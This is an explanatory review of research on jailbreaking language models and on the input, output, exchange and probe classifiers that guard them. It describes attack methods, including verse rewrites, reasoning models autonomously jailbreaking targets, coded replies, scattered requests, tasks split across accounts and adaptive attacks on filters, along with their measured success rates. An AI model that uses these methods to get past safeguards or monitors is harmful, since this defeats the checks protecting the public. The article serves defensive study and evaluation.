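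Galisai and colleagues told their judges to count a reply as unsafe whenever they were unsure. That rule matters little for direct requests, where refusals are easy to recognise, but a request for literary analysis can draw a vague reply that is neither a refusal nor much help to a criminal. The rule probably widened the gap between the two kinds of request, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The rewritten requests also included an analytical task, so they relied on competing objectives as well as an unfamiliar style.

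The verse itself may not matter much. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), Sorokoletova, who also worked on the poetry study, and eight colleagues examined how the open-weight model Qwen3-14B handles literary jailbreaks. They attribute the effect to an accumulation of stylistic irregularities rather than any single poetic device. If that is right, adding poems to the safety training would protect the model against poems but leave it vulnerable to other unusual styles.

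### Reasoning models as attackers

Rewriting a request once is a crude attack because the attacker learns nothing from the reply. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, Nature Communications) tested attackers that could adapt. Four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, each held ten-turn conversations with nine target models. They tried to obtain answers to 70 harmful requests, with no human help once a conversation had begun. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

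The study's often-quoted overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew the top score of 5 at least once across 36 pairings of attacker and target. With ten turns per pairing, each request had 360 chances. But even for cybercrime, the category in which the attackers did best, only 7.89% of individual replies got a 5.

The targets differed widely in how well their refusals held up. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two of the 70 requests (2.86%). The figure was 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34.29% for o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The attackers varied almost as widely. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score for 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%, partly because it kept telling its targets what it was planning.

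Two control experiments support the claim that the conversations made the difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests directly to the targets, DeepSeek-V3 did worst, with top scores for about 4% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker, only four of 900 replies got a 5. The second experiment used only one non-reasoning attacker, however, and Qwen3's poor results as an attacker show that reasoning isn't enough by itself.

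Hagendorff and colleagues' broader conclusions are less well supported. They say that non-experts can now jailbreak models, but a brief order to jailbreak the target did not work, and they had to refine detailed instructions through extensive testing, although other people can reuse such instructions once they exist. Hagendorff and colleagues also describe an "alignment regression", in which more capable models erode the safeguards of others. Four attackers from about the same period can't establish a trend across generations, and one of the newer targets, Claude 4 Sonnet, was by far the most resistant.

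The researchers also found a simple countermeasure, which was to attach a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had moved towards harm. In a test with ten of the requests and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages led to a top score with the reminder in place, and the average of the highest scores fell from 4.02 to 2.55. They did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt, but the evidence on strict system prompts suggests it could be quite a few.

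### Improving refusal training

Based on their diagnosis, Qi and colleagues trained models to stop partway through a harmful answer, using examples that start with one and then turn into a refusal. They found that this often made the models more robust to common attacks.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a similar result by presenting the safety training in stages. It compares this with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, by measuring how strongly each lowers the probability of every token in 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The staged models also better resisted attacks on the opening of the reply. This addresses the weakness that Qi and colleagues found, but a model that doesn't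 recognise a request as harmful is still unlikely to stop partway through its reply.

Another approach, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, tries to improve that recognition. Developers teach a reasoning model the text of the safety policy and train it to work out how the policy applies before it answers. This should help with mismatched generalisation, since the model can first interpret a strangely worded request and then judge whether the policy allows it.

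Comparisons between finished models give only indirect evidence of how much this training helps. OpenAI trained o4-mini this way, and Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers got top scores from it for about 34% of requests, against 61% for the older GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many other respects. The poetry study compares a closer pair from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 gave unsafe replies to 64.7% of the requests in verse, and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, to 39.0%, but both gave unsafe replies to 75% of the hand-written poems. Reasoning seems to help somewhat, even when it isn't specifically about policy, but it clearly doesn't make a model safe.

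Competing objectives call for a different change in training. A model trained to choose between full compliance and flat refusal has to sacrifice either helpfulness or safety whenever a request is ambiguous. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training the model to give the most helpful reply that stays within the policy, an approach it calls safe completions. Asked about a hazardous chemical process, such a model might explain the principle and the dangers but leave out the working details. This reduces the conflict because some reply can be both helpful and safe. If a user does talk the model into answering, the answer may still omit the details needed to cause harm.

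GPT-5's 6.1% in verse is consistent with this, but three Claude models had comparable or better results, at 0.6%, 5.5% and 9.7%, so the result can't be credited to safe completions in particular. Partial answers also make such studies harder to score, because a judge told to treat doubtful replies as unsafe may penalise a model for giving the kind of answer its developers wanted.

### When the test covers only the model

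Most of these experiments measure whether a prompt can get a model to answer, and a provider's other safeguards may still stop the answer from reaching anyone. Bisconti and colleagues say they did not assess filters placed after the model. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest filtering replies with judges like theirs as a possible defence, which would require more computing and slow replies, but they did not build it. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by The Indian Express on Claude's safeguards in general, said that they have many layers and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others."

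That is true, but a classifier might also have trouble with verse. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that other layers could reduce or amplify the effect, and only a test of the whole system can show which.

Results for closed models also may not reflect the model alone, because researchers usually reach these models through an API, where the provider may be running classifiers. Galisai and colleagues recorded no unsafe replies from Claude Opus 4.6 to requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 26.3% for requests they classed as cyber offences. The study can't show whether refusal training or a classifier stopped the weapons requests.

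A high harm score also doesn't mean the help was any good. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some answers by hand but could not confirm that the rest were accurate, and a confident but wrong answer about explosives could well earn a 5.

The doubt about filters doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer, because the user receives whatever a prompt can get the model to write.

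## How input and output classifiers work

An input or output classifier has to distinguish a chemistry student's question from a weapon-maker's, often before the model has finished its reply, and it has to use little enough compute to run on every conversation. Anthropic has described its system in detail, though it withholds some points for security. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) its successor.

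### From written rules to training data

Anthropic first writes a constitution, a list in ordinary English of the content that the classifiers should block or allow. The one for chemical weapons, for example, blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry and household products. Because this classifier is only meant to detect chemical weapons, its list of allowed content also includes making counterfeit money and hacking into hospitals, though Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with those either.

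A language model without safety training then uses the rules to write requests that cover each category, along with harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Refusal training often fails when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form, so it makes sense to show the classifier the same harmful content in many forms. More kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust.

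The training data also includes ordinary harmless requests from contractors. When Sharma and colleagues added the harmless examples generated from the list of allowed content, robustness improved by over 40%. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapon-making needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, so it misses more weapon-making.

Written rules also make the system fairly easy to change. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

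### Scoring a reply before it is finished

Both classifiers in the 2025 design are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The input classifier receives the request in a template with a question about whether the request is harmful, and its score is based on the probability it gives to each answer. Anthropic also trained it to block requests that try to set up a private code with the model, because the output classifier reads only the reply and might not recognise a coded one.

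The output classifier runs while the model is writing, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole reply before reading it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as that estimate passes a threshold.

Training a classifier to do this is awkward because each example has only one label, which applies to the whole reply. Let *y* be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *pₖ* be the classifier's estimate after *k* tokens. Training minimises

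*L* = *λL*ₙₜₚ + Σₖ BCE(*y*, *pₖ*)

where BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. Every position in the reply adds its own penalty, so the classifier does better if it recognises a harmful reply early. The term *L*ₙₜₚ measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, which was its original skill as a language model, and *λ* sets how much that counts.

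The system can't take back a decision to stop, so one false alarm is enough to ruin a harmless reply. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually change what *pₖ* means during training:

*pₖ* = (1 − *ω*) *σ*(*zₖ*) + *ω* max*ⱼ*₌₁…*ₖ* *σ*(*zⱼ*)

Here *zₖ* is the raw score at token *k*, *σ* converts it to a probability, and *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Once *ω* reaches 1, *pₖ* is the highest probability up to token *k*. If the classifier gives the first three tokens of a harmless reply probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the penalty at the third token is then based on 0.7.

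A classifier might correctly recognise a harmful reply only after the user has read the important part. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues cut off replies to 10,000 jailbreak attempts where the classifier would have stopped them. A language model flagged 117 of the shortened replies (1.17%) as containing harmful information.

### Choosing a threshold

*CT0* (2026) measures how lowering the threshold affects a fast input classifier. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 88.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% but wrongly flagged 16.2%. The harmless requests in this test resembled attacks, so both false positive rates are much higher than they would be on everyday traffic.

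A catch rate is therefore almost meaningless without the false positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector from Deepset that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. A detector from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but caught none of the directly harmful requests, though it was built to detect injected instructions.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on the false positive rate for three sets of harmless requests. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the limit was an increase of half a percentage point in the false positive rate.

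### What the 2025 version achieved

Anthropic had people attack an early prototype and ran an automated test on an improved version, and the two sets of results are easy to mix up.

The prototype's classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and 183 actively participated. They tried to get the model to answer ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent at least 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720.

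None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail the model gave without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but it had benefited from an error in the software around the output classifier, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

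The prototype was extremely strict, however. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have offered it to the public.

For the improved version, Anthropic expanded the list of allowed content, used more training data and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version guarded a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

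Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The increase was not statistically significant. Compute use rose by 23.7%, almost all of it from processing the input, because inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies only about 600.

The improved version was therefore practical to run, but it had not been tested in those 3,000 hours of human attacks. Synthetic prompts are a weaker test because they don't change in response to what the classifier blocks.

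Anthropic ran a more demanding test in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

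The participants had help that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them as attacks came in. Even so, the challenge showed that a determined group could find a universal jailbreak for this design within days.

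### Reading the request and reply together

In later tests, attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers by making the request and the reply each look harmless on its own, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the request first and then, as the model writes, scores each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. For example, a reply about "flavourings" may look harmless unless it is scored together with the earlier message in which the user proposed the word as a code.

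The change required no new training method. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier, so they gave it the reply to read as well. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and using it to read replies raised the cost of running the safeguards by about 50%.

Paid testers attacked the designs by trying to get answers to eight prohibited questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the two separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got all eight questions answered at that level of detail, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two against the exchange classifier also did this, but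 took 100 hours to find.

### Using a cheap classifier first

Nearly all traffic is harmless, most of it obviously so. A provider can save money by screening everything with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can produce many false positives because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Suppose an expensive classifier costs 3 units per exchange and a cheap one costs 1 unit. These prices are invented. For a million exchanges, the expensive classifier alone costs 3 million units. If the cheap classifier reads everything and passes on 10%, the total is

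1,000,000 × 1 + 100,000 × 3 = 1,300,000 units

which is 57% less. The cheap classifier now accounts for 77% of the bill, so making it even cheaper saves more than improving the expensive one. If the first stage cost practically nothing and passed on 5.5% of exchanges, the total would fall to about 165,000 units.

These proportions are close to Anthropic's. In the first staged system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, passed on about 10% of traffic and accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because a newer model in the second stage cut compute threefold by itself.

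A drawback of staging is that the second classifier never checks harmful exchanges that the first fails to flag. If the first flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches only 93.1%. Providers therefore set the first classifier's threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

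A low first threshold can also send too much traffic to the second stage. A staged system in *CT0* passed about 34% of the test requests to a larger model and still wrongly flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones. The test consisted mostly of attacks, so a smaller share of requests would reach the larger model in ordinary use, but the result shows that a second stage doesn't guarantee little computation or a low false positive rate.

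### Linear probes

A linear probe makes a first stage that costs almost nothing. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway in order to write a reply, and the probe only adds them up with different weights:

*pₜ* = *σ*(*W* · *ψₜ* + *b*)

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, and the weights *W* and the constant *b* are learned in training. In the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

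Probes are hard to train on labels that apply to a whole exchange. For example, two conversations might open with the same question about laboratory safety, but only one then turns to weapons. That conversation is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary training pushes the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, even though it is harmless in both.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by weighting the penalty at each token by

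*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ*/*τ*)

where *z̄ₜ* is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over the tokens of the exchange, and *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens with low scores have little weight, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless without much penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation has a large weight and costs the probe a lot. The averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

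The probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded attempts by human attackers. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the attackers had not been trying to fool a probe, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Anthropic's final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe to score every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a Haiku-based exchange classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the raw scores:

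*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| System | Compute cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
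| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which used the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

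The improvement in refusals is harder to judge because it depends on the baseline. The final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design on live traffic. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but it compares the final rate with the 0.38 percentage points it reported in 2025, which came from a small sample and a different version of the classifiers. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

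The final system went through about 1,700 hours of human testing, and no attack got all eight questions answered in even half the detail of an unguarded model. That is encouraging, but there were too few high-risk jailbreaks to rank the systems with much confidence. If the final system were no more robust than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. There would still be one or none about 12% of the time, even if every attempt were independent.

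The paid testers weren't the strongest possible attackers. They found no jailbreak that got the system with two exchange classifiers to answer every question in full detail. But experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed a similar design to detect a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products. The probes in the study read only the user's input, so they can't catch a request that looks harmless until the model answers it.

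Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long inputs, since Gemini accepts about a million tokens. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole input, so one harmful request among several software projects barely changes the average. This probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Using the highest value of a moving average instead cut misses to 1.7% but wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs, presumably because longer text gives more chances for a false alarm.

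The researchers' preferred design takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It also adds a small neural network, so it is not strictly a linear probe. On long inputs, it missed 3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless inputs, although they trained it only on shorter ones. Training a similar probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues also pair a probe with a language model, but they divide the work differently from Anthropic. If *s* is the probe's score, the system

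- allows the request if *s* ≤ *τ*₁,
- asks the language model if *τ*₁ < *s* < *τ*₂,
- flags the request if *s* ≥ *τ*₂.

Google's probe can allow or block an exchange by itself when the case is clear, whereas Anthropic's can allow one but never blocks one by itself. Google's combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either did alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

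Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. The Gemini results give some reason to doubt this. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests as narratives, their preferred probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. They did not test a probe that uses every layer, as Anthropic's does, and their subject, cyberattacks, may be harder because harmful requests look so much like ordinary security work. They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

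### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It then blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

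In general, if *π* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Catching every harmful exchange would raise the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. That is one reason Kramár and colleagues gave false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as missed attacks when they set their thresholds. They gave much less weight to false positives on security questions that resemble attacks, because they consider an occasional mistake there acceptable.

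Anthropic describes its 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. If harmful queries are as rare as in the example, the two rates are almost the same.

One wrong block in 2,000 exchanges would hardly bother most people, but wrong blocks are much more common on some science questions. The improved 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones didn't know enough chemistry. A provider may also decide that a capability is dangerous enough to justify more wrong blocks, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

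A single block is therefore poor evidence that a user means harm. If the invented provider closed an account after every block, it would be acting on about 50 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but weaker than they would be if false alarms were random, because a working chemist may trigger the same one every day.

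## How classifiers are bypassed, and what was changed in reply

A classifier scores only the text it receives. The model may infer a meaning that the classifier misses, and the user knows what the answer is for. The classifier sometimes fails to detect how the parts of a request fit together, or which question a reply answers. It also may not receive the other conversations in which someone pursued the same goal. Even when it has all the information it needs, it can misclassify content close to the threshold.

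### Requests in pieces and replies in disguise

Cunningham and colleagues report that human testers found two weaknesses in Anthropic's design with separate input and output classifiers. A user could scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, and the model would piece the request together even though the input classifier had not. The model could also reply in a code, like the "flavourings", that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the user's message.

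Anthropic addressed both with the exchange classifier, which took a lot of compute until the company found lighter versions. It helps with scattered requests because the model's answer often reveals their meaning. The evidence that it worked is encouraging but thin. Testers found two serious jailbreaks against the new design, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate. Even if the rate had not changed, they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance.

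These disguises also make the model perform worse, because a model that has to decode a request and encode its reply has less capacity left for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's ability to answer these questions. The first left much of that ability intact, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce performance less.

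An exchange classifier also has to detect harmful content when it is disguised. Anthropic built its first one from Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model than the Claude Opus 4 it guarded, so the classifier may miss content written in a code that the larger model can follow. Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model because of this kind of mismatch. A linear probe partly avoids the mismatch by using activations the large model has already computed. Anthropic also suggests training the guarded model to resist requests for disguised replies.

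### Tasks divided over many conversations

In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty targets around the world. They had split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic recognised the full operation only after combining evidence from separate sessions. Little in any one session would have triggered an exchange classifier.

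A divided task is hard to catch in time even when it all happens in one long session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 set-ups for monitoring AI agents on about 6,200 transcripts. One measure was AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks.

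The researchers also checked when each monitor gave its first warning. A useful warning falls between the agent's first commitment to harm and the completion of its goal, and all 17 set-ups did poorly at timing it. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker. A warning at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks legitimate, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. A language model wrote the agent's turns and simulated its tools, so warnings could be easier or harder to time in real sessions.

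If an attacker splits a harmful request across separate conversations, the provider has to keep track of earlier ones to detect it. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and small open-weight models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When the researchers split each question into innocent-looking ones for GPT-5 and had a weaker model combine the answers, the share of correct answers rose to about half.

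Llama Guard, Meta's freely downloadable safety classifier, was barely better than guessing at spotting these smaller questions one at a time, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on similar examples raised that to 0.76. Brown and colleagues then kept a record of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a classifier read them together. This improved the trained Llama Guard only slightly, to 0.79, but improved a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. The record seems to help most when the classifier can reason about what the prompts add up to.

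The record needs only a little storage and one extra call to a classifier. False positives are a bigger problem. They rose sharply when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history, which would be true of anyone who also uses the service for ordinary work. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to them, which fails when someone uses several accounts.

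Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped it. They found that an ordinary monitor caught almost every cyberattack divided within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. Their replacement works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new conversation for suspicion.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content, and places it in a group with similar conversations from any account.
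3. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in the group.
4. If the total passes a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. A single conversation with a high enough score also triggers this check.

The system detected attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor. It caused no noticeable delay for about 99% of traffic, because few requests reached the last step. Its advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. The simulations contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Misuse is probably much rarer on a real service, so the advantage there may be small. With grouping, a provider may also judge one customer's request partly by what strangers have written.

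*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ignores user accounts and instead trains a small model to recognise requests that serve the same harmful aim, even when their wording and topics differ. A second, unaltered model checks that ordinary requests on a shared topic aren't grouped with them. The paper reports that the system detects over 76% of harmful aims and wrongly flags fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. That could still mean nearly 2,000 wrong blocks per million harmless requests, about four times the rate Anthropic reports for its latest classifiers.

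The lead researcher's later work is more pessimistic. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a service could not link an attacker's accounts, none of ten policies could both stop tasks split across those accounts and keep false blocks low. They conclude that providers need something beyond the text of requests, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

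### Content near the threshold

The remaining kind of failure can occur even when no context is hidden. Xin and colleagues paired a harmful request for instructions on making a bomb with a harmless request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved in recent decades. They found that safety filters, their term for these classifiers, wrongly flagged the harmless request. The filters also wrongly flagged harmless requests that mentioned suicide or the Nazi party. A classifier that relies on such words will also miss harmful requests that avoid them.

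Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either the harmful content it misses or the harmless content it blocks, but increases the other. Using a second, stronger classifier for doubtful cases works better but takes more compute. Anthropic has also proposed writing training examples close to the boundary between allowed and disallowed content. Someone then has to decide case by case where that boundary is, and experts in chemistry or computer security may well disagree.

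### Published attacks against the whole pipeline

Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks on seven models to find out how attacks designed for models fare against a whole system. They passed the prompts through each of six filters, and the replies too where the filter allowed it. The attacks included automated searches, prompts written by another language model, disguised wording, requests framed as programming tasks, and gradual escalation over several turns. Five of the models were small open-weight ones, and the other two were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

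The filters were just as varied. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service check for harmful content, while Prompt Guard and InjecGuard check for signs of an attack. GradSafe examines how a model's internal calculations respond to a prompt, and o3 is a general reasoning model prompted to act as a judge.

To see how each filter affected ordinary users, Xin and colleagues also tested it on undisguised harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same topics. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

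| Filter | Recall | Precision | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 94% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 94% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 87% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 98% | 89% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 88% | 14% | 7.22 |

The study's main finding is that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. This is less impressive because one of the filters, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless request, and a filter that flags everything will detect any attack.

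The finding holds without Prompt Guard, mainly because of o3, which missed at most 9% of the harmful cases in any pairing of attack and model. A case counted as missed only if neither the prompt nor the reply was flagged. But o3 took about seven seconds per sample and flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Llama Guard was much faster and more precise, but it missed 48% of the harmful cases in its worst pairing.

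The test results also overstate the precision of all the filters, because half of the requests in that test were harmful, a far larger share than in live traffic. On the other hand, the harmless requests were chosen because they resembled harmful ones, so the filters should flag a smaller share of everyday conversation.

An attack's success rate against an unfiltered model can be a poor guide to whether that model can be released safely with a filter. One automated attack succeeded on 98% of the harmful goals against Mistral-7B with no filter. As filters, Llama Guard missed 8% of those cases and o3 missed 1%. The attack has to get past the filter to succeed, so its success rate against the whole system can't be higher than 8% with Llama Guard or 1% with o3.

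The poetry study's 43.1% has the same limitation, though Xin and colleagues did not test verse. Small differences between filters in their results mean little, because their tables contain a few impossible entries. One filter, for example, is listed as flagging 99% of the prompts in one pairing yet letting 29% of the cases through.

### Attacks designed for the classifier

The published attacks were designed to beat models, without these filters in mind. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, which is one designed for a particular defence. With OpenAI's moderation service guarding Mistral-7B, the ordinary version of an automated attack succeeded 28.4% of the time. A version adapted to the filter succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 97.6% without the filter.

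Xin and colleagues stress that the filter still made the attack harder, but the difference was small, since the adaptive version needed about 68% more rounds and these ran automatically. They tested only one filter, and its recall was second lowest of the six, so the result doesn't show that o3 or Llama Guard would be as easy to bypass. But it does mean that the low miss rates against published attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

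In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that an automated, adaptive attack on production classifiers had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

Few people could have carried out this attack at the time. It took the institute months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it notes that the repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

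UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem. It advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately, and to use several layers of defence. Work by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues gives some support to the first recommendation. Testers who knew how their monitor worked attacked it for two months, and the team found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar prompts in different accounts.

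Anthropic and OpenAI received the results before publication, and both have developed measures against this particular attack. The institute is still working with them to test their defences.

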